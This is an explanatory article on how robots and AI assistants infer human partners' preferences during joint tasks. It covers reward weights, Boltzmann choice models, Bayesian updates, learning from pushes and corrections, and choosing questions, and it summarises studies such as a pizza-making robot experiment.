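# How humans and AI systems learn each other's preferences by working together

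## Preferences, rewards and teams: the ideas needed

When a person and a machine do a job together more than once, each can learn what the other wants from what it does, says and corrects. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and psychology study this learning in software assistants and in robots that share a workbench with someone. A pizza-making team illustrates most of the ideas they use. The robot picks ingredients from a storage area and hands them to the person, who puts them on the dough. Both know the recipe, but the robot does not know in which order this person likes the ingredients to arrive, or how many containers the person will tolerate on the table at once. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this team in a laboratory to test whether a robot could learn such preferences during the task.

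### Goals and preferences

The team's goal is to make the pizza in the recipe, for example one with sauce, cheese, pepperoni, mushrooms and olives. A preference concerns how the team makes it. Candon and colleagues distinguish the two because failing to work towards the pizza is worse than making it in an order that annoys someone, and because the whole team knows the goal but only one person knows the preferences.

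Kate Candon gave everyday examples in Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). Some people clean up as they cook, and others leave the dishes to the end. A keen cook may want a robot only to wash up, while someone who hates cooking may want it to do everything. Even a perfectly dexterous robot would have no way of knowing which of the two it was working for. In another of her examples, some people like the cheese on top of a pizza, where it crisps, and others like it under the vegetables, where it melts. Those are arguably different pizzas, and a designer could just as well write the position of the cheese into the recipe. The boundary between the goal and the preferences is therefore partly a modelling choice.

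Other researchers distinguish task rewards from personal preferences in slightly different ways. Amin, Jiang and Singh imagine a machine that works for one person through a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, while the person's private reward stays the same. Whenever the machine surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person gives it a demonstration. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, let every member of the team, including the robot, have preferences or constraints about how to contribute, whereas the pizza robot has none of its own and must follow the person's.

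Sometimes the machine doesn't know the goal either, and it has to work out what the team is making before it can learn much about how the person likes to make it. In one trial in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot had fetched vegetables that could go into several dishes, so it asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl. The person answered the bowl, which suggested a salad. The person still marked one of the robot's steps, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake.

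### Rewards, features and weights

Most of this research uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is a description of the situation, such as which ingredients are on the pizza, on the table and in storage. An *action* is something a partner (either member of the team) can do in that state, such as placing the broccoli on the workstation or adding the pepperoni. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how good it is, and is the usual formal way to represent preferences. The states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another together form a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step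 choice.

Nobody could write down a separate number for every possible state of a kitchen. The common shortcut is to describe each state and action by a short list of *features*, written φ, and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The *reward weights* w set how much each feature counts. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with tasks like driving in mind, where people know roughly what matters but struggle to say how much of one thing they would trade for another. The pizza robot has eight features, six about the order of ingredients and two about crowding on the shared workspace. Someone who cares about putting cheese before sauce has a large positive weight on that feature, while someone who doesn't mind the order has a weight near zero.

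The total reward is R = R_goal + γR_pref, where R_pref is the weighted sum and γ sets how much preferences count against the goal. Since the robot already has R_goal and the features, it only has to learn the eight weights. Candon and colleagues also assume that the same weights apply to both partners' actions, so a person who reaches for the cheese first would also want the robot to bring it first. Without some such link, the robot could not learn what to do from the person's actions.

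The linear form is easy to read, which is why Candon and colleagues chose it. However, it cannot express a preference that depends on circumstances, such as wanting a clear table only when the pizza has many toppings, unless somebody adds a feature for that combination. It also omits anything that is not on the list of features, and Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a reinforcement learning agent is indifferent to whatever its reward function omits.

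A missing feature can also distort what the machine learns about the other features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then ten preferences. One version of an existing learning method had only two of the three features that mattered. Its performance fell as it received more preferences, because it treated feedback about the missing feature as feedback about the two it had.

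Another complaint, made by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is that a reward number records how much someone values an outcome but not why. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and a machine that watches her might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. She actually wants to avoid the flu, and a machine that misses this cannot predict what else she would do to avoid it. The pizza robot has the same limitation. Someone who wants one container on the table at a time might be short of space or might dislike clutter, and these reasons would lead to different preferences on a bigger table.

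### Three sources of evidence

Methods for learning a reward function differ mainly in the evidence they start from. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the machine watches what someone does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Preference learning* uses people's judgments, given as comparisons, ratings or rankings. For example, a robot might offer two orders of ingredients and ask which is better. *Inverse reward design* treats a stated goal as evidence about what the person intended. The standard example, from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), is a robot that drives through lava because its designer left lava out of the reward function. Similarly, in the kitchen, the instruction "cheese first" may suit the pizza on the table but not next week's.

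With any of these methods, feedback can also be explicit or implicit. *Explicit feedback* is evidence a person gives on purpose, such as an instruction, an answer or a press of a "good job" button. *Implicit feedback* is evidence from actions a person takes to get the task done, without intending to teach, such as pushing aside the olives the robot has just delivered.

Of the three methods, IRL has had its present name the longest. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) defined the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The central difficulty in that paper is that many reward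 functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell addressed this with a heuristic, choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) computed a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one.

Preference learning developed separately, out of research on ranking things such as search results. It joined this line of work most visibly in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents using people's choices between pairs of short video clips of the agents' behaviour. Developers later adapted the method to train chat assistants.

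The difficulty that Ng and Russell described remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. They also show that, for one class of problems, watching someone pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments does determine it, apart from a constant. The result is about idealized agents, but it gives some reason to expect a team that changes its recipe to learn more than one that makes the same pizza every night.

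### From a choice to a belief

To learn from a choice, a machine needs a model of how people choose. People don't always take the option they like best: they slip, or get distracted, or grab whatever is nearest. The usual model allows for this with the *Boltzmann rule*, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β R(s, a))

The probability of each action is its value of exp(βR) divided by the sum of those values over all available actions. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. The probabilities depend only on the product of β and R, so someone who cares a little and chooses carefully can have the same choice probabilities as someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

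The machine's *belief* is the set of probabilities that it gives to the person's possible preferences. After each action it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

P(w | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, w) × P(w)

The new probability of a set of weights is proportional to its old probability times the probability that a person with those weights would have done what this person just did.

Suppose cheese and sauce are both on the table, and the robot considers two kinds of people equally likely. One values putting the cheese on first at 1 and the sauce first at 0, and the other has these values reversed. With β = 1, the cheese-first person picks up the cheese 73% of the time and the sauce-first person 27% of the time. If the person picks up the cheese, the robot's probability for "cheese first" rises from 50% to 73%. The same choice on the next pizza raises it to 88%. If the robot had assumed β = 10, a single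 choice would have made it more than 99.9% sure, and with β = 0.1, only about 52%. The robot's confidence therefore depends heavily on β, which it cannot observe directly.

Versions of the model also differ in how far ahead they assume people look. Ramachandran and Amir replace R in the exponent with long-run value, which is the total reward someone could expect after taking the action and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Candon and colleagues use only the reward of the current step. They justify this by noting that each action in their task is a sizeable chunk of work and that rewards come often, but concede that the model would need to change where rewards are rare. The short-sighted version would misinterpret someone who takes an ingredient they don't yet want in order to clear space for one they do.

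### Watching an expert and working with a teammate

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person being observed is an expert who tries to maximize total reward and whose policy never changes, whatever happened in earlier steps. These assumptions are reasonable for a recording of a skilled driver, but they start to fail when the person is a teammate.

A person working with a robot has to get the task done while also giving the robot evidence of what they want. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a cooking study in which participants had only two steps to complete a recipe with a virtual robot. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is another name for an assistance game, a cooperative game in which only the human knows the shared reward.) Each partner could make one ingredient per step, and only the participant knew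 the recipe, so participants had to choose ingredients that both advanced the dish and showed the robot what it was. Outside the laboratory, people may neglect the teaching. Candon told Robohub that people who played a video game alongside a robot gave it little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. Newman (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that robots can still learn to assist someone from the ordinary goal-directed actions that person takes during the task.

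The machine's own actions also change the evidence it gets about a person's preferences. If the robot always delivers the sauce first, the person never gets the chance to show a liking for cheese first. A robot can also choose actions that lead the person to reveal more. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot that had to guess the recipe began with steps that most recipes share, such as fetching a bowl and a glass. That left the person to add yogurt, nuts and chocolate chips, which showed that the dish was a parfait. From the sixth step onward, the right recipe was always among the robot's top three guesses. A rival method that tried to become certain as fast as possible made early mistakes, such as fetching a tomato, and needed eight extra steps. One of the researchers played the human partner in these trials, so they show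 that the mechanism can work but not how a stranger would respond to it.

The person is learning too. Someone who notices that the robot is slow with the mushrooms may start putting them on last. If we assume the person is an expert with a fixed policy, this looks like a preference for mushrooms on top. But the person is adapting to the robot's slowness, and may drop the habit if the robot speeds up.

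### What makes the pair a team

A human and a machine are a team when they work towards the same goal and each chooses its actions based on what the other does. A robot arm that repeats one motion while a worker arranges everything around it is a tool, however sophisticated it is. Researchers on human-agent teams usually add that people should be able to see what the machine is doing and plans to do, predict its behaviour well enough to choose their own actions accordingly, and redirect it. A person who cannot see or predict what the machine does has little chance of learning anything about it.

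By this standard, a music service that learns a listener's taste is not a teammate, because the two have no job in common. A software assistant is not a teammate to someone who uses it once to look up a command, but it can be one to someone who divides a project with it for a month. The partners do not need equal standing. In the pizza team, the robot only fetches and the person only assembles, and only the person's preferences about how the work should go count.

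## How a machine infers preferences from what its partner does

To learn from its partner's action, a machine lists what else the person could have done, then scores the action and its alternatives under each preference the person might have. The Boltzmann rule turns those scores into probabilities that the person would choose each option, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to update the machine's belief about the person's preferences. The machine then chooses its own action based on the updated belief, the person responds, and the process repeats.

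### One update, step by step

Suppose the choice between cheese and sauce now includes a penalty for the wrong order. Putting the cheese on first earns +1 if the person prefers that order and −1 if they don't, and putting the sauce on first earns the opposite. The robot again starts with even odds on which order the person prefers. Both containers are on the table, and the person picks up the cheese.

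With β = 1, someone who prefers cheese first would put cheese on first with probability e/(e + e⁻¹), or 0.88, and someone who prefers sauce first would do so with probability 0.12. By Bayes' rule, seeing this choice multiplies the odds that the partner prefers cheese first by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, a probability of 0.88. A second cheese-first pizza raises them to about 55:1. With β = 0.1, each choice multiplies the odds by only e^0.2, about 1.2.

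| What the person has put on first so far | Probability of "cheese first" if β = 1 | Probability if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Cheese, cheese | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Cheese, cheese, sauce | 0.88 | 0.55 |

A robot that assumes β = 0.1 has to see twenty cheese-first pizzas in a row to become as sure as a robot that assumes β = 1 is after two.

These figures also depend on which preferences the robot considers. Suppose it allows for a third kind of person, who doesn't care about the order and picks each container half the time. If it starts with a probability of one third for each kind, then after two cheese-first pizzas at β = 1 it gives "cheese first" a probability of only 0.75 and "doesn't care" 0.24. Much of the confidence in the table comes from assuming that everybody has a preference.

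The available actions matter just as much. If the cheese is the only container on the table, people will pick it up whatever they prefer, so the robot should not change its belief about their preferences. A robot that wrongly thinks the sauce was within reach will treat the same action as evidence of what they prefer.

Next, the robot has to decide which ingredient to bring first. After one cheese-first pizza, and with only the original two preferences to consider, the expected reward of bringing the cheese first is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 if β = 1 and about 0.10 if β = 0.1. If nothing else affects the reward, the robot should bring the cheese first in either case. But suppose that the sauce is closer and that fetching the cheese first takes extra time, which reduces the team's reward by 0.5. The robot should still bring the cheese first if β = 1, but if β = 0.1 it brings the sauce, and the person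 never faces the choice. A low β can therefore slow the learning and also lead the robot to act in ways that prevent it from getting more evidence.

### Learning eight weights from actions and buttons

The pizza robot of Candon and colleagues learns its eight preference weights from the person's own actions and from two buttons, with which the person can mark what the robot just did as acceptable or unacceptable. The actions are the person's and the button presses concern the robot's, but both are evidence about the weights w that the two partners' rewards share:

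R_human = R_goal,human + γ w·φ_human

R_robot = R_goal,robot + γ w·φ_robot

For every piece of feedback, the robot stores a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones. When the person does something, that action goes into the accepted set, and everything else they could have done at that moment goes into the rejected set. When the person presses the "acceptable" button, the robot's latest action goes into the accepted set and its other options into the rejected set. A press of "unacceptable" does the reverse. The probability of a piece of feedback, given a set of weights, is then

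P(accepted | w) = (sum of B over the accepted actions) / (sum of B over all the actions in both sets)

where B = exp(β × reward) for each action. The robot uses the person's reward function for the person's actions and its own for button presses, and it can assume a different β for each. The likelihood of the weights is the product of these probabilities over all the feedback so far.

A press of "unacceptable" usually carries less information than a press of "acceptable". For example, a robot might deliver cheese, sauce or olives. Cheese is worth +1 and sauce −1 to a cheese-first person, the values are reversed for a sauce-first person, and olives are worth 0 to both. At β = 1, and with the goal reward equal for all three, approval of the cheese multiplies the odds on "cheese first" by 7.4, while disapproval of the sauce multiplies them by only 2.7, because the person might have wanted the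 olives. The rule for approval is also rather strong, because it treats every other delivery as rejected, although someone who approves of the cheese might have been just as happy with the olives.

Because the goal reward is part of the exponent, the robot can separate progress toward the goal from preference. If the recipe calls for mushrooms, nearly everyone will add them to the pizza, so seeing someone do it should barely change the weights.

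To find the weights, the robot keeps a collection of guesses. After each new piece of feedback, it adjusts every guess by gradient ascent, moving it in small steps towards weights that make all the stored feedback more likely. It starts from the previous guesses, which saves time as feedback accumulates, and averages the adjusted guesses to get its estimate. Candon and colleagues call the collection a belief, but in a looser sense than in the cheese example. Each guess moves towards the best-fitting weights, so the spread among them need not reflect how unsure the robot should be.

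### What the simulations found

Candon and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people. They ran 100 interactions of ten pizzas each, each with a randomly drawn preference, and repeated the test with β set to 0.1, 1 and 10. They measured error as the distance between the robot's estimate of the eight weights and the true weights. Averaged over the three values of β, the final error was 0.15 when the robot used both the buttons and the person's actions, 0.25 with only the buttons, and 0.24 with only the actions. The advantage of combining them was statistically significant.

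Surprisingly, the buttons did no better than the actions, even though the simulated person pressed one after every robot action and never pressed the wrong one. This is largely because of the β = 0.1 setting, where the robot treated these perfect button presses as nearly random and its error from buttons alone was 0.44. The reported averages imply that this error was only about 0.16 at the other two settings. Combined feedback had even lower errors at those settings, 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.09 at β = 10, but the averages imply that its error was about 0.28 at β = 0.1. Combining feedback thus helped most when the robot's assumptions about the reliability of each kind were reasonably accurate.

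Further simulations tested that dependence by having the robot assume the wrong β for the person's actions. This generally raised the error, most of all when the person chose fairly noisily (β = 1) and the robot assumed they were careful (β = 10). That result fits the cheese example, since a robot that overestimates β will mistake a slip for a strong preference. The β assumed for the buttons mattered less. When the button presses were perfect, the average error was 0.10 if the robot assumed a β of 10 and 0.12 if it assumed 1.

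While the robot in these simulations was learning preferences, it chose its deliveries by the goal alone. To test whether its estimates would lead to good behaviour, Candon and colleagues ran a separate simulation in which a robot acted on them, and counted how many of its actions differed from the best ones. This test shows how useful the estimates would be, but it leaves out how the robot's new behaviour changes what the person does next.

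### What happened with 21 people

The same team then had 21 people make pizzas with a real robot arm. A smaller tabletop robot spoke to them and sometimes reminded them to give feedback. Each participant made a practice pizza, chose a preference from a set that the experimenter explained, and talked through some hypothetical situations to check that they understood it. They then made three pizzas. Candon and colleagues ran the learning afterwards on the session data. They used the practice pizza to estimate each person's β for actions and for buttons.

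| Feedback | Final error in the weights | Share of robot actions that conflict with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.849 | 0.364 |
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 0.466 |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 0.333 |

Combined feedback gave the lowest error in the weights, but the overall test for a difference between the three kinds of feedback had p = 0.07. If the kind of feedback made no difference, differences at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Candon and colleagues did not directly test one kind of feedback against another. Watching alone did slightly better than the combination on conflicting actions, which are what a person would notice. Candon and colleagues advise caution about these results.

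The study supports only the conclusion that buttons alone were the weakest source. They came last on both measures, and their error was significantly above the average of the three. This may be because people who are busy making a pizza rarely press buttons, while every topping they add is implicit feedback. The study does not establish that adding buttons to observation helps. It also does not show that people work better with a robot that learns this way, because no participant interacted with a robot that had learned their preference.

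The errors were also several times as large as in simulation, although they were measured after three pizzas instead of ten. This is a little discouraging, because the task was easier than it would be at home. The participants had all chosen a preference that the robot's eight features could express, and had just rehearsed it. Someone in their own kitchen may have a habit that they've never put into words and that the features don't cover.

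### Preferences about who does what

Shared weights make sense for preferences about order or crowding, which apply whoever is acting, but they would work very badly for preferences about who does which part of the job. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a person unloading a dishwasher with a robot doesn't trust it with anything fragile, so they take out the glasses and china themselves and would like the robot to do the cutlery. A robot that assumed shared weights would see the person taking out the glasses and conclude that it should do the same.

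Zhao and colleagues avoid this by splitting the team's reward into three parts: one for getting the task done, one for the person's preferences about their own contribution, and one for the robot's constraints. The person knows all three parts, but the robot has to infer the person's preferences before it can plan for the total reward. In the dishwasher example, the person wants to do the glasses, and the robot can handle plates most safely because they stand upright. The robot therefore takes the plates and cutlery and leaves the glasses to the person.

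Inferring the person's part is harder here than in the cheese example, because what a person does depends on what they expect the robot to do. Zhao and colleagues assume that people are optimists. To score a possible action by the person, the robot assumes that it will respond in the best possible way, calculates the total reward the team would then get, and puts that figure into the Boltzmann rule. For example, someone who reaches for a heavy box that takes two to lift achieves nothing alone, so a model that left out the robot would treat the action as a mistake. The optimistic model treats it as evidence that the person wants this job and expects help.

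Zhao and colleagues built two versions of the robot. One chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under its current belief. The other gives extra credit to actions that lead to situations where the person's next choice could reveal a lot about their preferences. It stops adding this credit once the most probable preferences all predict the same action by the person, because nothing useful is left to learn.

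Over six simulated rounds, the team had to clear away three kinds of objects, some heavy enough to need both partners. The results depended heavily on whether the simulated person behaved as the robot assumed. Both versions did well with optimists but did worse than a rival method when the person was deliberately teaching, as that method assumed. A fairer test used a simulated person who expected the robot to act at random, which none of the methods assumed. When this person made no errors, both versions reached the best possible reward and the rival did not. The extra credit for informative situations reduced reward somewhat early on and did not significantly improve the result.

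A pilot study with five people gave similar results. Each participant played a short decluttering game with four robots. By the third and last round, teams with the information-seeking robot earned 86% of the best possible reward, and teams with the simpler version earned 72%. An older method that learns one combined reward function for the whole team reached 62%, and the method that expects deliberate teaching reached 48%. Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests on this small sample. The pilot gives some evidence that people playing such a game behave more like optimistic teammates than like teachers, but with only five people, this order could easily have arisen by chance.

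The model also has a gap that mirrors the pizza robot's. The person's part of the reward depends only on their own actions, so it can represent "I want to do the glasses" but not "I want the robot to do the plates slowly". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that capturing preferences about the robot's contribution would require adding the robot's actions to the person's reward function. Neither set of assumptions fits every preference, and the robot can't tell which set applies from seeing a person take one glass from a dishwasher.

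### Learning from a team before joining it

A robot can also start earlier, by watching people do the job together before it replaces one of them. For *Dec-AIRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) filmed four pairs of people sorting onions on a conveyor, which gave 40 recordings and about 25,000 combined states and actions. Their method trains one neural network to distinguish the real pairs' behaviour from simulated behaviour, and derives a shared reward function from that network's output. It then trains two policies, one for each partner, to earn the reward, and repeats the process until the simulated pair behaves much like the real ones. Each policy relies only on what that partner can see. A robot across the conveyor, for example, can't see whether the onion in its partner's hand is blemished, and may wrongly expect the partner to throw a good onion away when they are about to put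 it back. Across 2,304 states, the learned behaviour led to 27 clashes, such as both partners reaching for the belt at once, compared with 96 and 153 for two earlier methods that assume each partner sees everything. With a real robot in one of the two places, the team caught 75% of the blemished onions, while a pair of humans caught them all. That figure comes from only five sessions, in which lab members followed a fixed routine. The robot learns how those four pairs worked, so it still needs a way to update during the job if a new partner has different habits.

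### Pushing the robot

Besides doing their own share of the work, people standing next to a robot arm sometimes grab it and move it. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, giving way safely and then returning to their planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push for a reason. If a robot is carrying someone's mug high above the table and the person presses the arm down, the robot should infer that it has the wrong objective and keep the mug low for the rest of the trip.

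The general routine runs into a practical problem here. A person at a pizza table has a handful of options, but there is no end to the ways in which someone could push an arm, so the robot cannot list them all and score each one. Bajcsy and colleagues get round this in two steps. First, they translate the push into a whole path. The robot takes the path it had planned, bends it smoothly in the direction of the push, and treats the result as the path the person wants. Second, they approximate the Boltzmann rule by looking only at paths close to the planned one. The update then becomes very simple:

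new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets how far one push can move the weights. It comes from the prior, which penalizes weights far from the robot's initial guess. The model also includes a term for effort, on the assumption that people dislike it and won't push further than they need to, but this term does not depend on the weights and drops out of the update. The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights rather than a probability distribution over them, and replans its path every time the estimate changes.

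For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the total height above the table is 10 units for the planned path and 7 for the corrected path. The weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot plans a lower path.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The robot carried a cup while tilting it, holding it too high, or passing it over a laptop, and the participants had to correct it. Correcting the learning robot took significantly less force and less time in physical contact than correcting a robot that gave way and then returned to its original path, and the learning robot performed the tasks better. Participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and the other robot's at 1.7. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict. One participant thought that pushing hard enough made it fall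 into "another mode".

These results are much clearer than those from the pizza study, but the task was also simpler. Bajcsy and colleagues chose the right behaviour and showed it to the participants, so the experiment tested whether people could teach the robot a given objective, not whether it could discover what they personally wanted. In each task the robot had to consider only two features, its speed and the feature it was getting wrong.

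With more features, a push becomes ambiguous. Suppose that pressing the mug down also brings it closer to the laptop, so that the total distance from the laptop falls from 6 units to 5. The same formula then lowers the weight on that distance by 0.1, and the robot gives less priority to keeping the mug away from the laptop, which the person never intended. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) follows up the original work by trying to reduce such unintended learning from imprecise pushes. Someone may also need several pushes to make a single point, so *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets the pushes together instead of updating on each one separately. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can also change the scene instead of the robot's path. They might, for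 instance, move the laptop out of the way.

Another remedy is to let people explain a push in words as they make it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to extract three things from a remark such as "Stay away from the cones!": which features it concerns, how their weights should change, and how precisely the remark specifies the change. The first adjusts the prior so that the weights of the mentioned features can change freely, while the others stay close to their old values even if the push affected those features. If a driver nudges the wheel away from both a cone and a puddle but mentions only the cone, the puddle's weight therefore changes little. The method treats the proposed change as a second, noisy measurement alongside the push, and relies on it less when the remark is vague. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the error in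 the learned weights by more than 70% compared with using pushes alone.

The timing of a correction is also evidence of what a person prefers. Someone who watches a robot for six seconds before stopping it presumably found its behaviour tolerable at first and then less so. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used this idea to derive comparisons from 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked things up and put them down. Leading up to a correction, each moment counts as slightly better than the next. After it, each point on the person's path counts as better than the corresponding point on the path it replaced. The comparisons from after the correction were good at identifying where the person wanted the object to go. Those from before it were better at predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about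 0.9 seconds in the tuning runs, against 1.2 seconds for the later comparisons. Using both kinds worked well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the stronger kind on either. The results held for people whose corrections were not used in training.

No robot has yet acted on the values that Wang learned, so we don't know whether they would reduce how often people have to make corrections. The tests also used only trials in which someone intervened, so the predictions are about when a person will step in, not whether they will. One finding is still relevant to most of the methods described here. When Wang replaced a small neural network with a weighted sum of features, the error measure for identifying the person's goal rose from 0.07 to 1.57 for the best-performing kind of comparison. At least in this task, weighted sums missed most of the information in the corrections.

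## How a machine learns from comparisons, answers and stated goals

Instead of waiting for the person to do something informative, as in the methods described so far, the machine can ask a question. This may settle in seconds what would take several pizzas to learn by observation, but it distracts the person from the job.

### Comparing two ways of working

The simplest kind of question shows the person two ways the team could behave and asks which is better. Most researchers model the answer with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

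P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

R(A) is the total reward over all the steps in A. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(A)) shows that only the difference between the rewards matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

Suppose the pizza robot brings one container at a time in A and three at once in B, and the person values A at 3 and B at 2. They will choose A with a probability of 0.73, and would do the same if the values were 103 and 102. Working backwards from the choices, the machine can infer that someone who chooses A nine times out of ten values it about 2.2 more than B, since ln 9 ≈ 2.2. In practice, a machine rarely shows the same pair many times. It collects choices between many different pairs and adjusts its reward function to make those choices as probable as possible. This works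 whether the reward function is a neural network or a weighted sum of features.

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not whether they like either one, since someone who dislikes both still has to pick. As *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out, a choice between two options also provides at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. To single out one of a thousand equally likely sets of weights, a robot would need about ten answers, even if every question split the remaining candidates in half and the person never made a mistake. A robot that chooses its questions badly will need far more.

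### Which question to ask

A good question is one that people with different preferences would answer differently. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, measure this with *entropy*, which is 0 bits when an answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely:

expected information = entropy of the answer now − average entropy of the answer if the robot knew the person's preferences

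The last term is the person's own indecision, which would remain even if the robot knew their preferences perfectly. The table below applies the formula to the cheese-first and sauce-first people from the previous section, with rewards of +1 and −1.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's indecision (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese first or sauce first? | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
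| An ingredient in the recipe, or one that isn't? | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two deliveries that look almost the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cheese or sauce first, after two cheese-first pizzas | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The robot learns nothing from asking about the recipe because the answer is predictable. Both kinds of people want the ingredient in the recipe (by 5 units of reward, in this example), so hearing them say so cannot change the robot's belief about which kind it is working with. The robot can't predict the answer to the question about similar deliveries, but it learns nothing from that question either, because the person doesn't know what they will answer and the answer is just noise.

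An older method, called volume removal, often chose questions of that noisy kind. It picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate preferences. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and considers any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal halves that range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a question offering two identical options gets the best possible score under volume removal. Choosing questions by expected information led to faster learning in their simulations, and participants who worked with a real robot found those questions easier.

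Bıyık and colleagues have the robot stop asking when no question is worth the interruption. They assign each question a penalty and subtract it from the expected information, and the robot stops when the result is negative for every question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot in the table should ask about cheese and sauce at the start, but not after two cheese-first pizzas. It is hard to decide how many bits to subtract for an interruption. The measure also counts information that wouldn't change what the robot does. If the robot would bring the cheese first whatever the answer, asking only delays the pizza.

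### When to interrupt

During joint work, the burden of a question depends on its timing. The cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* gives questions a penalty that is highest just after it has asked one and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the dish, as a fraction of the maximum possible, exceeds the current penalty.

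Across 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot made an average of 4.9 mistakes per session when it could not ask questions. When it could, it asked about two per session and made 4.1 or 3.1 mistakes, depending on its language model. Questions improved its guesses about the dish even more. Without them, it was still sometimes wrong 60% of the way through a session, but with them its last wrong guess came within the first 7%. However, the simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes, and in trials with real people the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of processing at each step. Its method also treats all possible answers to a question as equally likely, so it can overrate questions with predictable answers.

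Over several days, a robot should need to ask less, because it can remember earlier answers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a household robot to decide each hour whether to help straight away or to ask first. It could ask what the person was trying to do or which specific task they needed help with. They scored the robot by what they call clarification utility:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

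The utility score counts every question as an extra step without successful help. A robot that helps correctly 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asks one question for every four steps of help, its accuracy must rise to 75% to keep that score. A robot that was already right 80% of the time could never improve its score by asking that often. Each step is an hour long, so the score penalizes a question someone could answer in ten seconds as heavily as an hour without successful help. Robots that could ask still had higher accuracy and utility than robots that only inferred, but all ten of the people they helped were simulated.

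People disagree about when they want a machine to ask them questions. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wore smart glasses while they put away household objects in a simulated home, to teach a robot who owned each object, what it was for and where it belonged. Each participant tried three arrangements: deciding for themselves what to teach, answering the robot's questions while tidying, and answering them afterwards.

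Overall workload was about the same in all three conditions, but the sources of effort differed. When participants led the teaching, they rated the effort of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 and 2.7 when the robot asked questions. They rated the need to think back to what they had done at 5.3 when the questions came afterwards, compared with 3.6 when they came during the task. Participants rated questions during the task as the most interrupting, though the overall difference in interruption was not significant (p = 0.096). Eleven participants liked questions during the task best, including one who would "rather be interrupted a few times on the spot than keep worrying afterwards". Five preferred to answer once they had finished, and two preferred to lead the teaching.

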